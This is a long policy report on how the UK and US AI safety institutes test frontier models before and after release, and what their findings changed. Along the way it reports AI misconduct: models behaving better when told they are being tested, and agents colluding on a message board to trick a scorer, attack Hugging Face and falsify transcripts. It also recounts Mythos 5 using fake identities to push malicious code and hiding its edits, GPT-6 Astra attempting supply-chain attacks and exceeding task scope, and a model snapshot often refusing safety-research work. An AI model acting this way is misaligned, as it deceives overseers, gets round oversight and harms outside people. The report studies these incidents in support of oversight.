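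A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, while the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result covers a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The models were also told about the test rather than left to notice it. But if the result holds more widely, a clean record in an obviously artificial test is no reassurance about how a model will behave in real use.

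Chinese models have this problem too. They went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months, as Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

Institutes can still learn from a model that suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion mainly casts doubt on its good behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A model can be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was when it concluded that real people were simulated. Tests of ability suffer less than tests of conduct, since a model cannot complete a hard task by pretending, although it could hold back and appear weaker than it is.

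### Before the model is submitted

A pre-release test begins when a developer is preparing to release a model. By then the model has been trained, and the company's staff may have used it for weeks or months to write code, run experiments and evaluate other models. The published testing arrangements don't cover this internal deployment, and two cases from 2026 illustrate what can happen during it.

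In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, but many used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. The cheating grew into an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the agents' conduct. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13, and that 700 of them joined the attack. In their reasoning, the motive they gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

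A pre-release test would probably have missed most of this. The main model involved was an internal one, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI was not preparing to release the internal model, so under the usual arrangements it had no occasion to submit that model for testing. Agents had also been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to a later OpenAI presentation that Greenblatt cites. Even an institute that had received the model would normally have tested only a few agents in its own environment, and would have been unlikely to reproduce hundreds of them sharing a company's infrastructure for days.

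Testers might still have noticed the underlying tendency. The agent that started the board had decided it could not solve its task legitimately. An institute can give a single model an impossible task and watch whether it cheats, and UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 caught the model going beyond the limits of its task. Such a result would have been a warning about the model's character, but testers could not have used it to predict a coordinated attack on another company.

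The investigation shows the value and the limits of company records. The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the opening of their report, reposted by the blog beSpacific (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, a far closer view than a product test offers. But they could not query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated. Their agreement also excluded the earlier episodes in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The records also needed checking, because more than 7% of the transcripts contained output that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were easy to spot, and they found no successful change to the underlying records.

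The second case concerns models that may never reach the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely, and that the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. The article shows that people close to the work are seriously worried about systems that outsiders cannot examine, but its sources are anonymous and it gives no test results, so it cannot establish how dangerous the models are.

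Some insiders favor keeping future frontier models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but without a planned release, nothing would trigger a pre-release test. A company could then use its most powerful model for research for years without an institute ever receiving it. Anthropic partly agrees. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

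Outsiders learn something about internal models from the companies' own publications. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, covers unreleased models and describes how the company monitors its staff's use of them. One of these models is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the report's chapter on misaligned behavior, but the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence, but they could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

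UK AISI has tried to simulate this period. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes test scenarios that imitate a model's work inside an AI company. This is probably the best an institute can do with access only to the model. But evaluation awareness is still a problem, and the scenarios depend on guesses about the tools and permissions the developer gives its agents.

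### What better observation would take

Earlier access would help most. If developers gave institutes a checkpoint when they first started using a model internally, testers could examine it before thousands of copies were running on company systems. They could also compare it with later checkpoints, which would reduce the problem of mismatched versions. If training gives agents access to real infrastructure, as at OpenAI, even the start of internal use may be too late, and the institute would need checkpoints from the training run.

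Incident reports would cover what a test cannot reproduce. After the Hugging Face attack, The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehavior systematically and to investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such reports would also improve an institute's process model, because a tester who knows how agents misbehaved at one company can design a test for the same tendency in another company's model. But a developer can report only what it has noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

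An institute would see a frontier model most closely if it had access to the developer's internal use of it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its safety claims, such as the claim that its monitors cover every internal use of its agents and would detect an agent that went rogue. A first pilot is under way with OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that testing before deployment can be the main means of control, so after release it would put more weight on staged launches, live data from models in use and repeated authorization.

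Developers have two main reasons to resist, security and trade secrets. An unreleased model could leak from any outside body that holds it or can use it without safeguards. UK AISI's own incident, in which an agent the institute was responsible for acted against real people, gives the security objection some force. A rival could also learn how a developer built its model from training records and unedited reasoning. Companies protect themselves through the terms they set. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing.

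These are good reasons to control where outsiders work and what they may publish, but weaker reasons to keep them out. The METR investigators read sensitive transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact their report. An institute's staff could work the same way, under government secrecy rules if necessary. Confidentiality is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI's agreement left out the effectiveness of its safeguards, though a brief investigation has to leave something out. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for their future work with Anthropic, which has since announced broader access for independent evaluators. So far these deeper arrangements are between companies and private evaluators, and a company that offers access by choice can also narrow or end it.

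## Which developers take part, and who is missing?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have announced agreements that let the American center test their models before release. All except xAI also have a known arrangement with the British government or UK AISI. The position of Meta, Amazon and Mistral is much less clear. The institutes have also tested several Chinese models, but only after their release.

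In the table below, "not established" means the question is open, since an agreement or test may exist that neither side has publicized. Cells without a date describe the situation in early December 2026. The table includes Z.ai, a Chinese developer, because both institutes tested its GLM-5.2 model.

| Developer | UK agreement | UK tests | US agreement | US tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, in its release week, September 2026 | August 2024, since renegotiated | GPT-5.5, by July 2026; stage not established |
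| Anthropic | February 2025 | Mythos 5.1 withheld, September 2026; Mythos 5.2 before release, reported December 2026 | August 2024, since renegotiated | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, by July 2026; stage not established |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Pre-release access reported June 2024 and October 2026; latest model not established | May 2026 | Not established |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not established | May 2026 | Not established |
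| xAI | Bletchley talks, November 2023; later agreement not established | Not established | May 2026 | Not established |
| Meta | Bletchley talks, November 2023; later agreement not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Amazon | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
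| DeepSeek | Not established | V4 Pro, after release, July 2026 | Not established | V4 Pro, after release, April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Moonshot | Not established | Kimi K3, after release, July 2026 | Not established | Kimi K3, after release, July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not established | GLM-5.2, after release, July 2026 | Not established | GLM-5.2, after release, July 2026 |

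At first, fewer developers took part than the Bletchley summit had suggested. In June 2024 Haven could confirm only that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their commitments to the British institute. The American agreements began that August with two companies, and the other three took another 20 months to follow.

An agreement also doesn't prove that a test took place. CAISI has not said which unreleased models it evaluated up to May 2026, so some of the gaps in the American columns may be tests that were not disclosed.

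### Why participation varies

Pre-release testers need a nearly finished model just when its developer is hurrying to launch it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies launched new models on September 22. A developer that waited an extra week for test results that month would have given its rival a week's advantage.

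The risk of a leak also grows with each institute that receives a model, so a developer may reasonably give access to one or two governments and refuse the rest.

A developer's relations with the current government can encourage or discourage participation. Axios described the US agreements of May 2026 as a sharp change for an administration that had put fast innovation first. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer in that position has a strong reason to cooperate with its own government's testers and to be careful about what it shares with other governments' testers.

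Open-weight release makes the largest difference to which developers take part. According to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, White House officials told leading AI companies in August 2026 that the government planned to review only closed models, which their developers keep private. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the main closed developers and contrasts them with Meta and Nvidia.

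Exempting open-weight models looks backwards on safety grounds, because testing before publication matters most for them. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can tighten the safeguards or switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published. The exemption may have commercial reasons, since American open-weight developers compete with Chinese companies that publish without any such review.

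### Testing without consent

Once a developer has published a model's weights, an institute can test the model without asking the developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 22 days later. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. To check its setup, it first reproduced scores that Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks.

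CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results understate how easy the model is to misuse, because CAISI tried to get past the safeguards only through prompting, and anyone who runs the model themselves can remove them.

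An outside test can also correct a developer's own account. In DeepSeek's published results, its V4 Pro model matched American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

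Politics affects which models CAISI tests. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. When the first one appeared in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it made clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Later reports, however, include results favorable to Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. CAISI is more open to criticism for uneven disclosure than for propaganda. It publishes detailed results on Chinese companies, but the public terms of its agreements include no promise to do the same for unreleased American models.

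Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test the two institutes ran between those dates. According to TechInformed, the testers ran only a selection of their evaluations because of the way the model was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Moonshot could still have acted on that finding by keeping the weights private, but it has since published them.

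Tests of American models can partly make up for the late start on testing open ones. AISI found that on cyber tasks GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking skill today, defenders can expect a freely downloadable model to have a similar skill within a year. They can't predict from this how well the open model's safeguards will work.

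### The White House request of September 2026

To test a model, a foreign institute needs more than a willing developer. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms on September 1, 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 went on general sale with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in those areas, went only to vetted users. UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, the form from which it could have learned the most about what the model could do.

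Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed UK AISI before a release for the first time. Anthropic had written that only US organizations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The British Cabinet Office would say only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic and other companies. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

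The probable reason came out on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

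The official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies", the official explained, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with it. It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly understood it to cover those launched on September 22 (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), while the other accounts refer only to new models.

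On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes, and that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by the Straits Times, adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two news reports, but it lasted 40 days counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

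Access did resume in practice, since the institute later tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But the episode showed that one government can cut off another's access to a model by influencing the developer, even if the other's institute, budget and laws stay the same. Here a request was apparently enough. Britain had no legal remedy, because neither its memoranda nor any British law compels a company to share a model. It regained access through diplomacy, and this administration or the next could make the same request again.

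The American position has some logic, because if a model can find flaws in widely used software, it is safer for fewer people to have it before those flaws are fixed. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and a second skilled team might find flaws the first one missed. Asking both institutes to test at the same time, under the same secrecy rules, would have preserved most of the head start on repairs.

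### Five developers, three of them tested

Good results from the developers that take part can be accurate without being representative of the whole market. Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users and each is about to release a model. The three most careful let an institute test their models. The invented figures below give the chance that each model has a serious flaw, such as safeguards that an untrained user can defeat to get real help with a pathogen.

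| Developer | Takes part | Chance of a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1% |
| B | Yes | 2% |
| C | Yes | 3% |
| D | No | 10% |
| E | No | 30% |

Over many such releases, the institute would find serious flaws in about 2% of the models it tested, while the average across all five developers is 9.2%. The institute cannot work out the higher figure from its own results, because it would see the same 2% if D and E were as careful as C.

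Assume that the tests are perfect, that A, B and C repair every flaw before launch, and that flaws are independent. The chance that at least one of the five models is released with a serious flaw then falls from 41% to 37% (1 − 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.37). If the institute had instead tested only E, and E had made its repairs, the chance would have fallen to about 15%, so testing E alone would have reduced the risk far more than testing three developers that were already careful.

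The real market is less clear-cut than the example. Nobody has shown that the developers that take part are the most careful ones, and some may take part mainly to please their government. They also build the most capable models, so some of the worst possible releases would come from them. The results for Chinese models do give the example some support, though. In CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

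Competition makes the gap harder to close, because each developer that stays out raises the cost of taking part for the others. If testing delays C's launch by three weeks, and C loses $20 million in sales to D and E each week, then taking part costs C $60 million even if the institute finds nothing wrong. If all five developers had to wait three weeks, most of those customers would have no competitor to switch to, and C might lose only a small part of that sum.

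The burden on developers can be much lower in practice. An institute can often test while the developer is still running its own checks, and the developer gets free expert work and some goodwill from government. But a developer like C has the most reason to drop out, because it is less careful than A and B and more likely to get a result that forces a longer delay. If C dropped out, the rate of serious flaws that the institute found would fall from 2% to 1.5%, even though no model had become safer.

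## What have institute tests changed?

Developers have fixed flaws that institutes reported, in one case within a business day, and Anthropic redesigned a defense system after another report. But the public record contains no case of a developer delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release because of an institute's finding.

An institute's findings can lead to change in four ways. The institute may report a flaw privately to the developer, which then fixes it. The developer may use the institute's results when it rates how dangerous a model is. The institute may publish its findings, prompting customers, politicians or security teams to react. Other testers may adopt the institute's methods. Most of the documented changes came from private reports.

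### Private reports and repairs

The most detailed accounts date from September 12, 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that does computer tasks for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

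This is the clearest case of an institute making a difference, because the flaws were new to OpenAI and were in a product people were already using. The repair was also quick, and OpenAI had no launch to postpone.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer. From May 2025, its testers looked for ways past the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response and let them try again, and the two teams met about once a week. The testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the flaw, OpenAI re-engineered part of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing a general way around them would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI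 would probably have banned the account. OpenAI had chosen not to tie the testing to any one launch, and it released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while the work was going on.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both institutes tested several versions and found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of others. One finding led it to "fundamentally restructure" its safeguards to remove a whole class of weakness. This is the most far-reaching change any developer has publicly credited to an institute. Anthropic did not give the cost or the dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the redesign took or whether it delayed a launch.

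These repairs made safeguards harder to defeat but did not make them secure. By December 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. All the models it tested were still vulnerable to jailbreaks (techniques for overriding safeguards), according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Developers would have released hardly any models if they had withheld every one that could still be jailbroken.

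### System cards and risk ratings

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has separate sections for UK AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) and its monitorability (how well an overseer can follow what it is doing). Anthropic lists evaluations by UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the ways it identifies risks. Institute results therefore reach the people who assess models inside the companies. But a system card section only discloses the results, and the developer may have made the same decision without them.

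A test result can also give a developer a reasonable argument for releasing a model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage by any of the four, although the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to do the work.

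UK AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra were less favorable than OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, called it the company's most aligned model. In a new OpenAI test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target, Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. UK AISI published its results on September 28, 25 days after the release. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

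The two tests used different situations, so both results may be right. But customers who read only the launch announcement would have thought better of the model than the institute's evidence justified. Gooding also reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had found Astra exceeding the scope of its tasks. No public account describes OpenAI changing the model or restricting its use because of UK AISI's finding.

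### The hardest simulated network

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI published its results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that UK AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Zero Energy is harder because its designers did not plant a way in. A model has to find its own path through a company network whose design had passed a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that specialists spent five months building the range, with design help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

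GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under the same conditions is above about 78% at the 95% confidence level. Those conditions favored the model, since the cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

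The result supports the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models, the highest level of cyber risk in its own framework. A model can reach that level in either of two ways, according to OpenAI:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, when given only a general goal.

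Zero Energy provides strong evidence, mainly about the second, because it was a carefully secured target and the models attacked it without help. A network with alert defenders would have been a harder test.

OpenAI had reached its rating well before UK AISI published. In August, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and that it had expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that day, already had a section on the evaluations that informed its assessment of Critical cyber capabilities.

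UK AISI may have given OpenAI its results earlier in private, but OpenAI also had other evidence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the hard challenges in one of its test suites rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. The institute added independent confirmation from a body that does not sell the model. That confirmation matters to a government or a bank deciding how seriously to take OpenAI's rating, but it did not determine the rating.

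### Who acted on published results?

The Zero Energy result first had a visible effect outside OpenAI when it was published. The NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day. It is too early to know how many have done so.

The British government had already acted on the general trend. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by the NCSC and DSIT, the science department that houses UK AISI, cites the institute's evaluations as evidence that models were improving quickly at cyber tasks. It describes weekly hackathons in which government teams and specialists from both bodies used frontier models to scan public code from across government for unknown flaws. The hackathons were a change in practice, although the institute's results were only one reason for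 them. The paper also warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real flaws.

Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials in June to defend CAISI's published research, arguing that the findings on DeepSeek let businesses avoid unsafe models. The letter shows that at least one politician valued the reports, but it gives no figures on businesses that changed supplier. The institutes' published warning about Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop Moonshot from releasing the model's weights.

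### The July 2026 testing incident

The test with the most visible consequences was one that went wrong. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

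The institute's review found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

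UK AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had no system designed to monitor runs in real time. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. But the model behaved the same way in some runs with the necessary instructions, so the prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

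The institute published its account on August 4, a week after the alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify affected users. Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On September 9 Anthropic said it planned to assess the transcripts itself.

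Anthropic and UK AISI both published their analyses on October 23. Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). In UK AISI's technical report, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failures in models from several developers, although they were most prominent in Mythos 5.

Newer models behaved better when the testers replayed the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Even if better training explains it, the incident may not have prompted that training, since developers were already trying to prevent this kind of behavior.

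The best-documented changes after the incident were at the institute. Along with its tighter network controls and live monitoring, it began checking that agents could solve each task by the intended route. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic published an analysis of its model's conduct, but no source describes a specific repair to Mythos 5 that followed from the test.

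### Methods that others can adopt

UK AISI wrote up these lessons for other evaluators as well as for itself, and it gives away much of its software. It released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, in April 2024. It has since added ControlArena, for experiments on controlling AI agents, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of its sandbox. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

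Publishing testing tools could have a wider effect than any single repair, because a good test can expose the same flaw at many companies, including those that won't give an institute early access. The effect is also harder to trace, since developers may not run a published tool, or may run it without changing a release in response to the results. To claim credit for a change, an institute would need to know which developers added a test because of its work and what they did after a bad result.

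### Has any finding stopped a release?

The table sets out the main cases. In each of them the developer alone decided how to respond to the finding.

| Test | Developer's response on record | Time taken | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fixed two flaws | Within one business day | None; product already on sale |
| UK AISI: OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Made several kinds of fix after more than a dozen reports | During testing from May to August | None on record; two products launched meanwhile |
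| CAISI and UK AISI: Anthropic's classifiers, by September 2025 | Patches and one redesign | Not published | None on record |
| UK AISI: Mythos 5, July 2026 | Published its own analysis | 80 days after the institute's report | None on record |
| UK AISI: GPT-6 Astra's conduct in simulations, September 2026 | None on record | Not applicable | None on record; model already released |
| UK AISI: Zero Energy, December 2026 | None on record | Not applicable | None on record; both models already released |

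OpenAI and Anthropic have limited access to some models, but no source attributes these limits to an institute's finding. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a small group of organizations first and planned to open it to all paying users within days. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only through an invitation-only program for defensive security work.

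A short delay could easily escape notice, for example if a developer moved an unannounced launch from Tuesday to Friday to repair a safeguard. But the record makes it unlikely that a developer has openly attributed a long, costly delay to an institute, because both sides would have had good reason to publicize it as proof that voluntary testing works.

### What would developers have fixed anyway?

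Nearly all of this evidence comes from the institutes and the companies they test. NIST supported its claim that CAISI's work had produced "concrete security improvements" by referring readers to the blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies probably described their repairs accurately, but they chose which cases to describe. A developer that dismissed a warning would have little reason to announce it, and an institute that exposed the refusal might lose access to the next model. The public record therefore contains successes and very few refusals, however common refusals actually are.

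Even an accurate list of repairs would not show what would have happened without the institute. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Some of the flaws that UK AISI reported might have turned up in that testing a week later, while others might have remained until an attacker found them.

An institute and a developer could estimate the difference the institute's tests make by testing separately and comparing their lists of flaws. Suppose the institute finds 12 flaws, the developer finds 20, and eight appear on both lists. The developer fixes all 12 flaws the institute found, but only four of those fixes depended on the institute. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, by a method ecologists use to count animals. The developer found eight of the institute's 12, or two-thirds. If its 20 flaws are also two-thirds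 of the total, there are about 30. The two teams together found 24, so about six are still undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently. If both tended to find the same easy flaws, more than six would remain. The 2025 tests could not have met this condition, because Anthropic gave the institutes a list of weaknesses it already knew about. Sharing the list was a sensible way to find new flaws quickly, but it made the institutes' contribution harder to measure.

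Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that its purpose is to get flaws repaired quietly, and that by this standard the ChatGPT Agent case was a complete success. The UK AI Security Institute says its safeguards work aims to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The UK government (2025) likewise said the institute was helping companies fix weaknesses before their systems were widely used. Publicizing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and if a developer fixes each problem as testers find it, there may be no reason left to delay a launch.

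The reply works well for flaws that a developer can repair in a few days. It is much weaker for a finding like the one about GPT-6 Astra's conduct, where the problem may be in the model itself and fixing it could require months of retraining or a narrower release. Secrecy also doesn't have to continue after a repair. Software companies often publish a flaw once they have fixed it, and UK AISI and the NCSC have explored a similar disclosure system for AI safeguards. If institutes also published how many of their findings developers had declined to act on, without describing the flaws, outsiders could begin to judge how often advice is enough.

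## Who can direct, silence or defund an institute?

In Leveson's hierarchy, a body that supervises companies has supervisors of its own. The US center (CAISI) and UK AISI have little protection from theirs, because no statute fixes their tasks. In 2026, without a vote in Congress, US officials replaced CAISI's director, restricted what it published, changed its name and, according to press reports, told its senior staff to answer to the White House.

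### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, and dropped him within days. The department said it had settled on someone else while Burns was still onboarding, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War had declared the company a supply chain risk.

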